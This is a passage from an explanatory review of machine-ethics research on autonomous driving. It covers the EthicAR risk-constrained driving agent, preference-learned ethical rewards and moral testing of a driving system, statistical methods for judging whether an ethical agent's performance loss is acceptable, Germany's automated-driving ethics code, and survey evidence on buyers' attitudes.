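The results don't include speed or progress, so they don't show how much time the ethical version lost. The planner already calculates a separate penalty for slow progress on every possible path, so it could easily record how much progress it gives up at each step to reduce risk. This figure would contain no learning error, unlike the performance loss of a trained agent.

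### How EthicAR learns to limit risk

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) uses a very similar measure of risk to train the driving agent EthicAR. The agent's upper level chooses a speed, a position across the road and a time of up to two seconds in which to reach them. Its lower level turns these targets into a smooth path and steers the car along it. The upper level also has a memory of recent observations, because a single observation isn't enough to predict what other drivers are about to do.

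The driving reward covers speed, progress, comfort, arrival and collisions. The ethical cost combines the same three quantities as Geisslinger and colleagues' score, again with equal weights. EthicAR maximises the driving reward and uses the Lagrangian method to keep the expected ethical cost below a limit of 0.6, 0.75 or 1. A selfish version of the agent has a cost based only on the risk to itself.

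The ethical cost is close to zero for most of a drive, so an agent that practises on randomly chosen memories would rarely see a dangerous one. EthicAR uses *prioritised experience replay*, which selects memories more often if the agent's estimates for them were badly wrong. Each memory has an error $\delta_r$ in the estimated reward and an error $\delta_c$ in the estimated cost. Its priority is

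$$p = \frac{\rho\,|\delta_r| + |\delta_c|}{1+\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\delta_r}{\delta_c}$$

with ρ kept between 0.2 and 5. The larger of the two errors therefore gets more weight. An uneventful moment with both errors at 0.1 has a priority of 0.1. A near miss with a reward error of 1 and a cost error of 5 has a priority of 4.3, so the agent may practise on it up to 43 times as often.

In the MetaDrive simulator, Li and Okhrin trained the agents on 1,300 traffic scenes that the self-driving company Waymo had recorded in American cities, and tested them on 75 others. The table shows the average risks with the cost limit at 0.6. The standard agent learned from the driving reward alone. The penalty agent had the ethical cost subtracted from its reward, but had no cost limit. The constrained baseline had a cost limit and prioritised replay, but no memory of recent observations.

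| Agent | Risk to itself | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Penalty | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Constrained baseline | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| EthicAR without prioritised replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
| EthicAR, selfish version | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| EthicAR | 0.029 | 0.071 |

EthicAR posed 82% less risk to others than the standard agent. The selfish version posed 75% less, so most of the improvement did not depend on considering others.

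Prioritised replay and memory seem to matter mainly for staying within the limit. As Li and Okhrin tightened the limit from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.6, EthicAR's risk to others fell from 0.099 to 0.088 and then 0.071. The constrained baseline's risk fell from 0.166 to 0.145, then rose to 0.213. With the limit at 1, only EthicAR stayed within it during training.

At the two tighter limits, EthicAR was safer for its own passengers than the selfish version, but at the loosest limit it was riskier for them, at 0.031 compared with 0.025. Li and Okhrin also highlight the safer result, and infer from it that cooperative driving protects the car as well.

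Another, simpler explanation may be that EthicAR had to drive more cautiously in general. The same limit is stricter for the ethical version because its cost includes the worst possible harm even when a collision is unlikely. Separating the effects of cooperation and caution would require comparing ethical and selfish agents that drive equally fast.

### Whether EthicAR lost any progress

All the agents' training rewards levelled off at similar values, which suggests that EthicAR lost little performance. Li and Okhrin don't report how often the agents collided or reached their destinations in the 75 test scenes, or how fast they drove, so the rewards are the main evidence.

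However, a long delay might not reduce these rewards. At each step, the agent earns up to 0.7 points for its speed, in proportion to how close it is to a desired speed. Suppose the route is 100 metres long, the desired speed is 10 metres per second and there are ten steps per second. A car at the desired speed takes 100 steps and earns 70 points for speed. A car at half that speed takes 200 steps and earns 0.35 points on each, which also comes to 70. The reward for progress depends on distance, so it is also the same for both cars. Without discounting or a time limit, the slower car loses no reward by arriving ten seconds later.

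The reward also penalises crashes lightly. It gives 25 points for arriving and subtracts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. A car that drives halfway along the same route and then hits a pedestrian earns 35 points for speed and loses 15 for the collision, which leaves it with 20, while a parked car gets none. Knox and colleagues found this fault, a higher score for crashing than for staying parked, in most of the published driving rewards they checked. A better driving reward might therefore have removed some of the danger that EthicAR avoided, even without an ethical cost.

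Li and Okhrin revised the paper in November 2025 under the title *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. In this version, they report that EthicAR had 25% to 45% fewer conflicts "compared to matched task successes" and that comfort measures stayed within 5%. The results cover two benchmarks and five random seeds. In traffic research, a conflict is usually a near miss, so these percentages don't directly measure a reduction in collisions.

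If "matched" means that the agents compared were equally successful, EthicAR didn't avoid conflicts simply by failing to reach its destination. But the comparison would then hold success constant, so it couldn't show how much the ethical cost reduces success. The comfort figure doesn't show this either, because a waiting car can also score well on comfort.

### Behind a cyclist and at junctions

In August, Li and Okhrin also described four scenes, all with the cost limit at 0.6. In one, the car follows a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The standard agent steers slightly to the side, then tries to overtake through an uncomfortably narrow gap. EthicAR without prioritised replay and the constrained baseline attempt similarly risky manoeuvres. The full version of EthicAR stays behind the cyclist until the scene ends, and its risk to others never exceeds about 0.1.

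This scene also shows a weakness in *time to collision*, a common safety measure defined as the time until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and direction. Once the standard agent has steered to the side, its path no longer meets the cyclist's, so the time to collision becomes infinite. The measure then indicates no danger, even though the car is about to pass so closely that a small swerve by the cyclist could cause a crash.

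Staying behind the cyclist probably causes a noticeable delay. If the cyclist rides at 5 metres per second and the car could otherwise drive at 12.5, following for 200 metres takes 40 seconds instead of 16. This 24-second delay is much larger than any in Wu and Lin's simulation, where a rescue could require just one lane change.

The second scene is set at a junction without traffic lights, where the car and another vehicle both need to turn left across each other's path. The car has priority, but all the agents give way. The standard agent does so late. Four seconds into the scene, it is 0.4 seconds from a collision, and its risk to others reaches 0.7, although it doesn't crash. EthicAR keeps the risk lowest throughout. Since every agent lets the other vehicle go first, EthicAR's extra caution may delay it very little.

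In the other two scenes, giving way prevents a crash. In one, a vehicle turns right onto the main road in front of the car, which has the right of way. The standard agent and the version without prioritised replay both hit the vehicle, the constrained baseline narrowly misses it, and EthicAR lets it in. In the last scene, an oncoming vehicle turns left across the car's path. The standard agent crashes, while EthicAR and the constrained baseline slow down and let the vehicle pass.

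An agent that crashes at a junction loses 10 points and misses the 25 it would have received for arriving, so giving way can increase the task return. However, Li and Okhrin selected these four scenes, so we can't infer from them how often this happens. Across the wider set of test scenes, EthicAR had only three moments when the car was less than two seconds from a collision and its risk to others was above 0.25. The standard agent had the most.

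### Learning ethics from two people

EthicAR's designers wrote its ethical cost themselves. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to learn one from human judgements, for emergencies in which braking can no longer prevent a collision. Their component would then take over from the ordinary driving system and choose whether to continue straight, swerve left or swerve right. It learns from the reward

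$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{base}} + 0.7\,R_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,R_{\text{explicit}}$$

The base reward covers basic safety rules. The learned reward comes from a model trained on pairs of decisions, for which people chose the more ethical one. The explicit reward can include either of two penalties:

- The utilitarian penalty is proportional to the number of people the action injures.
- The Kantian penalty is 100 points if the car swerves and injures someone, and otherwise zero. Mbrice and colleagues intend it to stop the car from using one person as a means of saving others.

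λ is zero by default, which switches off both penalties, and the researchers report no experiment that isolates the penalties' effect. The Kantian penalty also conflicts with the rulebook that Mbrice and colleagues used to mark the agent's answers. The rulebook always requires the car to continue straight, but the penalty would let it swerve into an empty lane.

Mbrice and colleagues designed their data to fit the driving simulator CARLA, but their agent doesn't drive in any simulator. Each of their 200 scenarios is a list of 40 numbers, including the car's speed and the number of pedestrians in each direction, and the agent makes one decision per scenario. They trained it on 160 scenarios and tested it on the other 40.

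Under the utilitarian rulebook, the correct action is the one that injures the fewest pedestrians. The agent trained with human feedback chose it in 17 of the 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When Mbrice and colleagues instead trained the agent on the scenario's own reward, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that people preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to saving the most lives, and that the agent faithfully learned this preference.

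The errors of the agent trained with human feedback seem more likely to come from a fault in the learned reward than from a general reluctance to harm people by swerving. Swerving left was correct in half of the 200 scenarios, but the agent never did it. If the test scenarios had the same mix, this alone accounts for 20 of its 23 errors. The agent did still swerve right, although a general reluctance should have discouraged both directions. Mbrice and colleagues also describe the learned reward as overfitting to noise in the human preferences, which is hard to reconcile with the agent having learned those preferences faithfully.

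The human feedback also came from just two people, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't support their broader claim that this kind of training teaches ethics as humans live it.

The 90.3% figure is probably an average taken during training instead of a test result, because it doesn't correspond to a whole number of scenarios out of 40, 160 or 200. It is also a peak, so comparing it with the other agent's final score favours the agent that reached it. The task is easy even without human feedback. The agent's input includes the number of pedestrians in each direction, so a short program that picked the direction with the fewest would follow the rulebook almost perfectly.

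Under the Kantian rulebook, the agent learned to continue straight every time. Mbrice and colleagues rightly treat this only as a check that the training worked, because an agent that ignored its input could do the same.

The experiment shows that feedback from a few people can lead an agent to depart from a stated rule. It can't show how much an ethical rule reduces driving performance, because the agent has no journey to complete. Accuracy also doesn't measure harm, since a wrong choice that injures one more person counts the same as one that injures ten more.

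### Testing a finished driving system

Researchers can also check a driving system's behaviour without retraining it. In most dilemmas no answer is clearly correct, so Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, compare related scenarios. They change one feature of a scene and check whether the system's decision changes, or stays the same, as a moral principle requires. They propose four principles for crashes that the car can't avoid:

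- It should treat people equally, whatever their age or gender.
- It should protect humans before animals.
- It should keep the number of casualties as low as possible.
- It should protect pedestrians who obey traffic rules before those who break them.

Tang and colleagues tested one system, the driver built into the commercial simulator VTD, and present two cases. They made a collision unavoidable by starting the car at a high speed, such as 100 km/h. When a woman was ahead of the car and a girl was in the left lane, the car tended to hit the girl. When a pedestrian and a wild boar were on a crossing, it hit the pedestrian.

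These cases reveal outcomes that a developer should investigate, but they don't establish that the system favours adults over children or boars over people. A driver that only avoids whatever is directly ahead would also swerve towards the girl. Swapping the woman and the girl would test this explanation. If the car then hit the woman, its decision depended on position, not age. Tang and colleagues also give no collision rates, so it isn't clear how consistent the behaviour was.

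The test would still be useful for systems like EthicAR, because it covers the whole car, including the part that detects people. Tang and colleagues cite earlier research in which detection software missed children about 20% more often than adults. Li and Okhrin assume accurate detection in their simulations, so such a bias wouldn't appear in their results, even if it put children in much greater danger on a real road.

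### When ethical driving loses time

In these simulations, the loss of progress seems to depend largely on who would be harmed in a collision. A driver who squeezes past a cyclist saves time at little personal risk, but the cyclist could die. A rule that protects the cyclist therefore makes the car wait, with little benefit to the car. At a junction, a crash would stop both vehicles and could injure the people in either, so giving way also protects the car's own journey. In that case, an ethical cost can both reduce collisions and improve progress.

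If this is right, the average loss will depend heavily on where the car drives. A car on narrow streets full of bicycles would lose more time than one that mostly crosses junctions with other cars. An average over mixed traffic scenes could be close to zero even if the car lost a lot of time on some streets.

It is still unknown how much time an ethical agent would lose, partly because the studies use measures that can't be converted into one another. Geisslinger and colleagues analysed the 100 highest risks in 2,000 scenarios, whereas Li and Okhrin averaged risks over 75 scenarios. Their formulas are nearly the same, but a planner that is better on one measure could be worse on the other. The number of conflicts in the later EthicAR results depends on how close two road users must come to count as a near miss. Neither of the other systems has a measure equivalent to the accuracy of the Ethical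 Decision Head.

The driving systems could be compared if journey times, arrival rates and collisions per drive were available for each agent. Another useful comparison would be an agent with no ethical cost but a much higher penalty for collisions. If that agent were as safe for others as EthicAR and no slower, an ordinary driving reward could replace the ethical cost. If it still passed cyclists too closely, the difference in journey time between the two agents would show how much time EthicAR gives up to protect them.

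The simulations may also underestimate the long-run loss, because no road users in them learn to exploit the car's behaviour. Geisslinger and colleagues mention pedestrians who might step in front of an autonomous car because they know it will stop. Drivers could similarly learn that a car like EthicAR gives way even when it has priority, and the car might then wait at junctions far longer than it does in recorded traffic.

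## When a small performance loss is acceptable

A designer may have to decide whether to accept a performance loss long before anyone knows its exact size. Wu and Lin, for example, called their rescuing car's slightly lower return reasonable. Spelled out in full, the argument for accepting such a loss has four premises:

1. The loss that researchers measured is the real loss.
2. It is a loss of convenience, such as a delay, and puts nobody in more danger.
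3. The ethical gain matters more than the loss.
4. No cheaper method would bring the same gain.

If all four are true, the loss is acceptable. In most of the experiments so far, at least one of them remains untested.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose an ordinary car has an average return of 100 and an ethically trained car has an average return of 97, each with a standard error of 2. (The standard error shows how much an average would typically vary if researchers repeated the whole experiment.) The standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.83, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference is

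$$-3 \pm 1.96 \times 2.83$$

which runs from about −8.5 to +2.5. Zero lies inside the interval, so an ordinary test finds no significant difference between the cars. But −8 lies inside it too, so the same data are compatible with an 8% loss. The fewer runs a study has, the wider this interval becomes, and the easier it is to find "no significant difference".

This mistake is common in medicine. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 studies from the 1990s that investigated whether two treatments were equivalent, or claimed that they were. In 59 of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test had found no difference.

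Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a similar case, an earlier study by Knopov that compared two training methods with two runs each. The methods' scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a test of whether the true difference was below 0.01 was inconclusive. With two runs per method, the test had about a 3% chance of showing that the difference was that small. An 80% chance would have required about 12 runs per method, even if the methods were exactly equal.

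It is better to ask whether the data rule out a loss large enough to matter. Researchers first choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they would consider unimportant in practice. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the usual test, in which a method counts as non-inferior if the whole 95% interval for its loss lies below the margin. The test is one-sided because it would not be a problem if the ethical agent performed better. Medical researchers often use it when a new treatment has some other advantage. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* gives the example of a blood-thinning tablet that patients can take without regular monitoring. Ethical agents are similar, because their advantage lies outside the task.

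With a margin of 5%, the ethical car in the example fails the test, because its loss could be as high as 8.5%. If the standard errors were 0.5 instead of 2, the interval for the difference would run from about −4.4 to −1.6. The loss would then be statistically significant, but the car would pass, because the largest loss in the interval, about 4.4%, is smaller than the margin.

Such precision takes many training runs. If returns vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5, six runs per car give a standard error of about 2, and 100 runs give one of 0.5. If the measured loss stayed at 3 points, about 50 runs per car would be enough to pass with a 5% margin.

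Testing the same trained agents on more drives can't replace doing more training runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns students not to treat a million data packets from one simulated network as a million independent observations. He suggests at least 10 independent runs, and preferably 30. Singh and colleagues did three training runs per setting, which is little evidence of how a fourth agent might have behaved, however many episodes they tested. Wu and Lin did 150 runs, which might well be enough to support a claim of non-inferiority, but they set no margin.

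Researchers can choose a margin that suits them. *Equivalence and noninferiority trials* treats a margin as a judgement about what matters, and says that researchers should therefore justify it in advance. The margin for a new drug should at least be smaller than the standard drug's proven benefit over a placebo. Otherwise a useless drug could pass. Similarly, if training improves a car's return by only 4 points over random driving, a car that had learned nothing could pass with a margin of 5 points.

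Percentage losses depend on where the reward scale starts. If the designer gave both cars an extra 300 points for completing the drive, their returns would be 400 and 397, and the loss would shrink from 3% to 0.75% without any change in their driving. Margins in seconds or crashes avoid this problem. Small losses can also accumulate. If a designer adds ten rules and each lowers the remaining return by 5%, the car ends up with about 60% of its original return.

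The performance loss between the two trained agents is the right figure for someone deciding whether to use this particular car, even if it differs from the price of morality.

### Whether the loss is only a delay

The 3-point loss in the example could come from lost time, additional crashes or both. Wu and Lin blamed lane changes because they saw little difference in collisions. This again treats a failure to see a difference as evidence that there is none, and here a mistake could mean accepting more crashes.

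Crashes therefore need their own, much stricter margin. Suppose an ordinary car crashes once in 100 drives, and the designer wants to rule out more than one additional crash per 1,000 drives in the ethical car. Even if both cars crash equally often in testing, each needs about 76,000 test drives before the 95% interval is narrow enough. On real roads, where crashes are far rarer, the number would be much higher.

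A simulator can run that many drives fairly easily. The designer can also limit crashes during training to the ordinary car's rate, so that any performance loss from ethical behaviour has to come from slower trips rather than more crashes. If the agent stays within that limit in testing, the loss is only one of convenience, at least in the simulator.

A minute's delay matters more, however, when a passenger is on the way to hospital with a heart attack. A designer could give the car a separate policy for emergencies, as human drivers do. The average loss over ordinary drives would then not apply to emergencies, so a study would have to measure the loss there separately.

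### Whether the gain is worth it

Even a negligible delay is hard to justify if the gain isn't ethical in any serious sense. Vishwanath and colleagues found that some experiments in machine ethics were closer to learning preferences than learning ethics. In one, a robot chef learned to cook meals that its owner would like. In two others, an agent played a "vegan" version of Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counted as unethical. They also found that most researchers didn't specify whose ethics their agents should follow.

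A designer might reply that the argument only requires comparing one gain with one loss, not a complete theory of value. If the car loses a minute and a confused pedestrian leaves a fast road alive, the minute matters less under Singer's principle and most rival theories. The reply is much weaker for wounded cats, because people disagree about how much inconvenience an animal's suffering justifies, and it hardly works at all for Pac-Man's ghosts.

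The gain also has to be large enough, and a report of "significantly more rescues" doesn't show that it is. With enough test drives, one additional rescue in 10,000 drives would be statistically significant. If the car lost a minute on every drive to achieve this, each additional rescue would take about 167 hours of passengers' time. That may still be worth it for a life, but a reader could reasonably ask whether those hours could save more people in some other way.

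### Whether a cheaper method exists

Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compared ethical agents with agents that had no ethical training, rather than with agents trained by a rival method. Few teams used the same test tasks. So even when a comparison shows that a method improves conduct, a simpler method might have done as well with a smaller performance loss.

When researchers included a rival method, it sometimes did better, as the handwritten reward did in Dubey and colleagues' milk room and the artificial conscience did in the text games. The four methods in Craftax gave very similar results, which is better evidence that the remaining loss was hard to avoid.

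The method that reduces performance least may not involve retraining. Wu and Lin's car can only steer or go straight. A real car could switch on its hazard lights, warn the cars behind it and call the police, which would take almost no time. This might save fewer people than stopping would, but the designer should compare stopping with calling for help before comparing it with driving past.

Nobody can rule out every method that would lose less performance, and a designer who waited for proof would never release an ethical agent. It is fair to ask only that researchers try the obvious alternatives and tune them with equal effort. If someone later finds a method that loses less performance, the old agent was still better than one without the rule, but designers no longer have a good reason to accept the extra loss.

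### Three ways to judge the same rescue

The argument so far does not settle how small a loss must be to be acceptable. Suppose the ethical car has a return of 97, the ordinary car has a return of 100, and the ethical car rescues one more person in every two drives. It then loses 3 points per drive, or 6 points per additional person rescued. If each return has a standard error of 2, the result could be anything from a gain of 5 points per additional rescue to a loss of 17, even if the number of rescues is known exactly. If the standard errors are 0.5, the loss is between about 3 and 9 points.

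To give the points a meaning, say that the car loses one point for every ten seconds of delay and 600 points for a crash. A rescue that loses 6 points then takes either one minute or an additional crash risk of one percentage point. A designer could judge the loss in any of these ways:

- by an exchange rate, such as at most 10 points per person rescued;
- by a fixed budget for the loss, such as an average of 5 points per drive, however many people the car rescues;
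- by giving human life strict priority over everything else.

The table applies them to four versions of the case.

| Rescues and what they take | Exchange rate | Fixed budget | Strict priority for life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person every two drives, one minute each | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Four people on every drive, one minute each | Acceptable | Too much | Acceptable |
| One person every ten drives, five minutes each | Too much | Acceptable | Acceptable |
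| One person every two drives, 1% crash risk each | Acceptable | Acceptable | No clear answer |

The best defence of an exchange rate is that it saves the most people for any given total loss. A car that spends five minutes on one rescue but refuses one-minute rescues elsewhere could have saved five people in the same time. An exchange rate also helps compare methods. If two methods make the same number of rescues, one that loses 5 points per rescue is better than one that loses 20.

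The limit is hardest to justify when a rescue would take slightly too long. At 10 points per rescue, the car will accept a delay of 100 seconds to save someone but not 110. Few people would defend leaving a person in fast traffic to save less than two minutes. Raising the rate to 600 points would allow a delay of 100 minutes, but like an oversized rescue bonus, it would also make the car accept a near-certain crash, so the car needs separate limits for time and danger.

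The average loss per rescue can also be misleading. If an agent loses 1 point on each of nine rescues and 51 on a tenth, the average is 6, which is within the limit of 10 even though the last rescue lost about five times that limit. A designer who wants to apply an exchange rate therefore needs to know how many points the agent would lose on each further rescue, which a trade-off curve shows better than an average.

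A fixed budget is easier to plan around. A taxi company can promise its passengers that ethical driving will add no more than 50 seconds to an average journey, and a regulator can check that promise. The budget also limits the demands on the car, which could grow without limit under Singer's principle. A non-inferiority margin works as this kind of budget, combined with a statistical test.

If the budget applies to each drive, the car stops helping after 50 seconds even on a night of flooding, when people are stranded on every street and need help most. A budget also sets no minimum for the gain, so a badly trained car that loses 4 points per drive and rescues nobody stays within it. The designer could suspend the budget in disasters and require a minimum number of rescues, but would then have to judge again what a rescue is worth.

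### Strict priority and the German ethics code

Germany's ethics code for automated driving gives human life strict priority in some situations. A commission appointed by the federal transport minister set out the code's 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The rules are non-binding recommendations, according to Bird & Bird's *Guidance notes on automated driving published*.

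Rule 7 of the German code requires a car to accept damage to property or animals when harm is unavoidable and this would prevent injury to people. The simulated drivers in Wu and Lin's cat task did the reverse, so a car that learned from them would violate the rule, unless the cats represent injured people.

The German government's 2021 draft law on autonomous driving (*Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*) sets a similar priority. It requires an accident-avoidance system that puts protecting human life first when different kinds of harm are unavoidable. If the car can't avoid endangering one person or another, the system must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

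Neither text requires a car to stop for a stranded pedestrian. Rule 7 concerns harm in an emergency, so applying it to a passenger's lost time extends the rule. The extension seems natural, since a passenger's minute is surely worth no more than a damaged car. The best argument for it is that small conveniences, however many, can then never add up to a reason for letting someone die. If time could be traded against lives at some exchange rate, a long enough delay would always justify a death.

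Rules 2 and 3 of the code allow automated cars on the road if they do less harm than human drivers, even though some risk remains. The commission also rejects the idea that safety always comes before freedom. A car that had to avoid all risk could never move, so putting safety first makes sense only for clear and immediate dangers, and someone still has to decide which dangers those are.

The commission itself raises the hardest case for rule 7, in which a car could protect someone from injury by damaging a road tanker or a power installation. The resulting oil spill or loss of a city's electricity could injure many more people. The commission admits that a general rule can't cover every such situation. It adopted rule 7 anyway because no software can reliably predict distant consequences, while the rule is feasible with present technology and should prevent the most harm in most cases.

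A rescue that raises the crash risk by 1% is also difficult to judge because a human life may be at stake either way. Rule 9 forbids "offsetting" victims against one another, and it forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. The second prohibition protects a pedestrian on the pavement, but its implications for a driver in the next lane are less clear, because that driver also creates traffic risks. It's also unclear whether a 1% increase in risk counts as a sacrifice.

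In its discussion of vaccination, the commission suggested that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduces the risk to every road user equally, since nobody knows beforehand who will be harmed. If everyone were equally likely to need rescuing and to be hit during a rescue, the 1% risk would be in everyone's interest. In reality, confused elderly pedestrians would receive most of the benefit and drivers would bear much of the risk. The commission couldn't agree on whether a car should save the greatest number when several people are already in immediate danger, and it recommended further study.

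Strict priority therefore seems right for short delays but of little use when dangers compete. In those cases, the designer has to decide roughly how much risk to one person is acceptable to reduce the risk to another, within the limits of what people who gain nothing from the rescue can be expected to bear. A budget for lost time is most useful as a warning. If following a rule takes far more time than expected, the designer should find out whether more people need help or the car is driving badly.

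### Putting several values into one number

All three ways of judging a loss start from task return, which already combines speed, comfort and perhaps safety. In *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) object that combining different moral considerations into a single reward hides the conflicts between them and encourages the agent to exploit gaps in the measure. For example, a car that rescues two people and injures one could have the same ethical score as a car that rescues one and injures nobody.

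Ghasemi and Crowley are equally critical of fixed rules, which they think fail in ambiguous or changing conditions. They want researchers to aim for virtues, meaning habits that persist when circumstances change, and to test whether an agent keeps them when its incentives or the other agents change. A small performance loss measured in one setting may therefore not be enough to judge whether an agent is acceptable. A car with a fixed rescue bonus may help everyone in light traffic and nobody in rush hour, and a 3% loss measured in light traffic would not reveal that change. Someone who accepts trading ethical behaviour against performance at a set rate would say that the car responded correctly because helping in rush hour sacrifices more performance, while Ghasemi and Crowley would presumably say that it never had a disposition to help.

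Their remedies include giving each value its own reward and choosing only among policies that meet a minimum standard on each. They also discuss a method that penalises an agent for departing from a model of virtuous behaviour:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

Here $R$ is the agent's reward, $L$ measures how far its action probabilities are from the virtuous model's, and λ sets how much that distance counts. In a game inspired by *Papers, Please*, agents chose the honest action more often as λ rose. But λ acts as an ethical weight, so the agent is still maximising a single number. Ghasemi and Crowley concede that this may be unavoidable in standard reinforcement learning. They also call for measurements of how raising λ affects learning speed and final reward, which would amount to measuring the same performance losses.

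Their criticism seems right about evaluation but less convincing about decisions. Researchers can easily report delays, crashes and rescues separately. But a car that reaches a stranded person has to stop or drive on, and either choice in effect ranks the values involved. Minimum standards make part of that ranking explicit, but they don't help when no policy meets all of them.

### Cars that people praise but won't buy

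The loss also has to be acceptable to the people who buy the cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed American internet users about cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save more lives. In the first of six surveys, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

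Participants were much less keen to own a car that would sacrifice its passengers. In the third survey, they imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each type of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 19 for this car and 50 for one that always protected its passengers. Participants were also less likely to buy a car if the government regulated these choices. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood was 59 without regulation and 21 with it.

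Bonnefon and colleagues warn that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. Suppose self-driving cars would save ten lives a year in a city because they crash less often than human drivers, and a self-sacrificing setting would save one more. If lives saved rise in proportion to sales, the setting does more harm than good once it deters more than one buyer in eleven.

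This is a serious objection to cars that sacrifice their passengers, but it doesn't apply as easily to cars that delay them by a minute. The participants compared a stranger's death with their own or a relative's, and the outcomes were certain. Nobody asked them whether they would buy a car that occasionally stops to help. The German commission also refuses to impose a duty of self-sacrifice on a car's users, so its code doesn't require the cars participants were reluctant to buy.

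The answers may also be a poor guide to what people will do. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys, and Bonnefon and colleagues themselves say that attitudes to a new issue may change. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues had people make such choices while driving a virtual car, including in one condition that involved self-sacrifice. In general, the participants spared as many people as they could, but they weren't in real danger or buying anything.

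A weaker version of the problem remains. Each owner would like other people's cars to stop for strangers while their own drives on, and a competitor could sell a slightly faster car by leaving the rule out. The temptation is smaller when the performance loss is small. Requiring every car to follow the rule would remove the competitor's advantage, and a minute's delay should put off far fewer buyers than the prospect of being sacrificed, although nobody seems to have tested this on actual buyers.

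### What a study should report

Readers who judge losses differently need different figures from the same experiment. Even in medical journals, where reporting standards are established, papers don't always include these figures. *Quality of reporting of clinical non-inferiority and equivalence randomised trials* found that most trial reports defined a margin, but only about a third explained which advantage was meant to offset a slightly worse result. The trial's own data confirmed that advantage in a quarter of the reports.

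For an ethically trained agent, a useful report would include:

- the task return of both agents without any shaping reward, and the difference with its 95% interval;
- the margin, the reasons for it, and confirmation that the researchers chose it before seeing the results;
- the number of independent training runs, and how much effort went into tuning each agent;
- delays, crashes and near misses as separate figures, with a note of who bears each;
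- the number of people helped or harmed, both on average and in the worst episodes;
- the cost of each further rescue at several ethical weights;
- results for at least one simpler method, such as a handwritten penalty;
- whose ethical judgement the rule represents, and the conditions in which the agent did badly.

Krishnamachari recommends that any experiment include conditions where the method doesn't help, because readers then find the result more credible. For the ethical car, these might be heavy traffic, or a road with so many people in need that the car never reaches its destination.

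In the running example, the researchers would report 100 training runs for each car, a margin of 5 points set in advance, and a loss of 3 points with an interval from 1.6 to 4.4. They would explain that the loss consisted of 30 extra seconds per drive, that a separate test had ruled out more than one additional crash per 1,000 drives, and that the car rescued one more person every two drives. They would also report the number of people saved by a car that only called the police. A passenger could then decide that one extra minute per additional rescue is acceptable, while a taxi company that can spare only 20 seconds per journey could reject the car.
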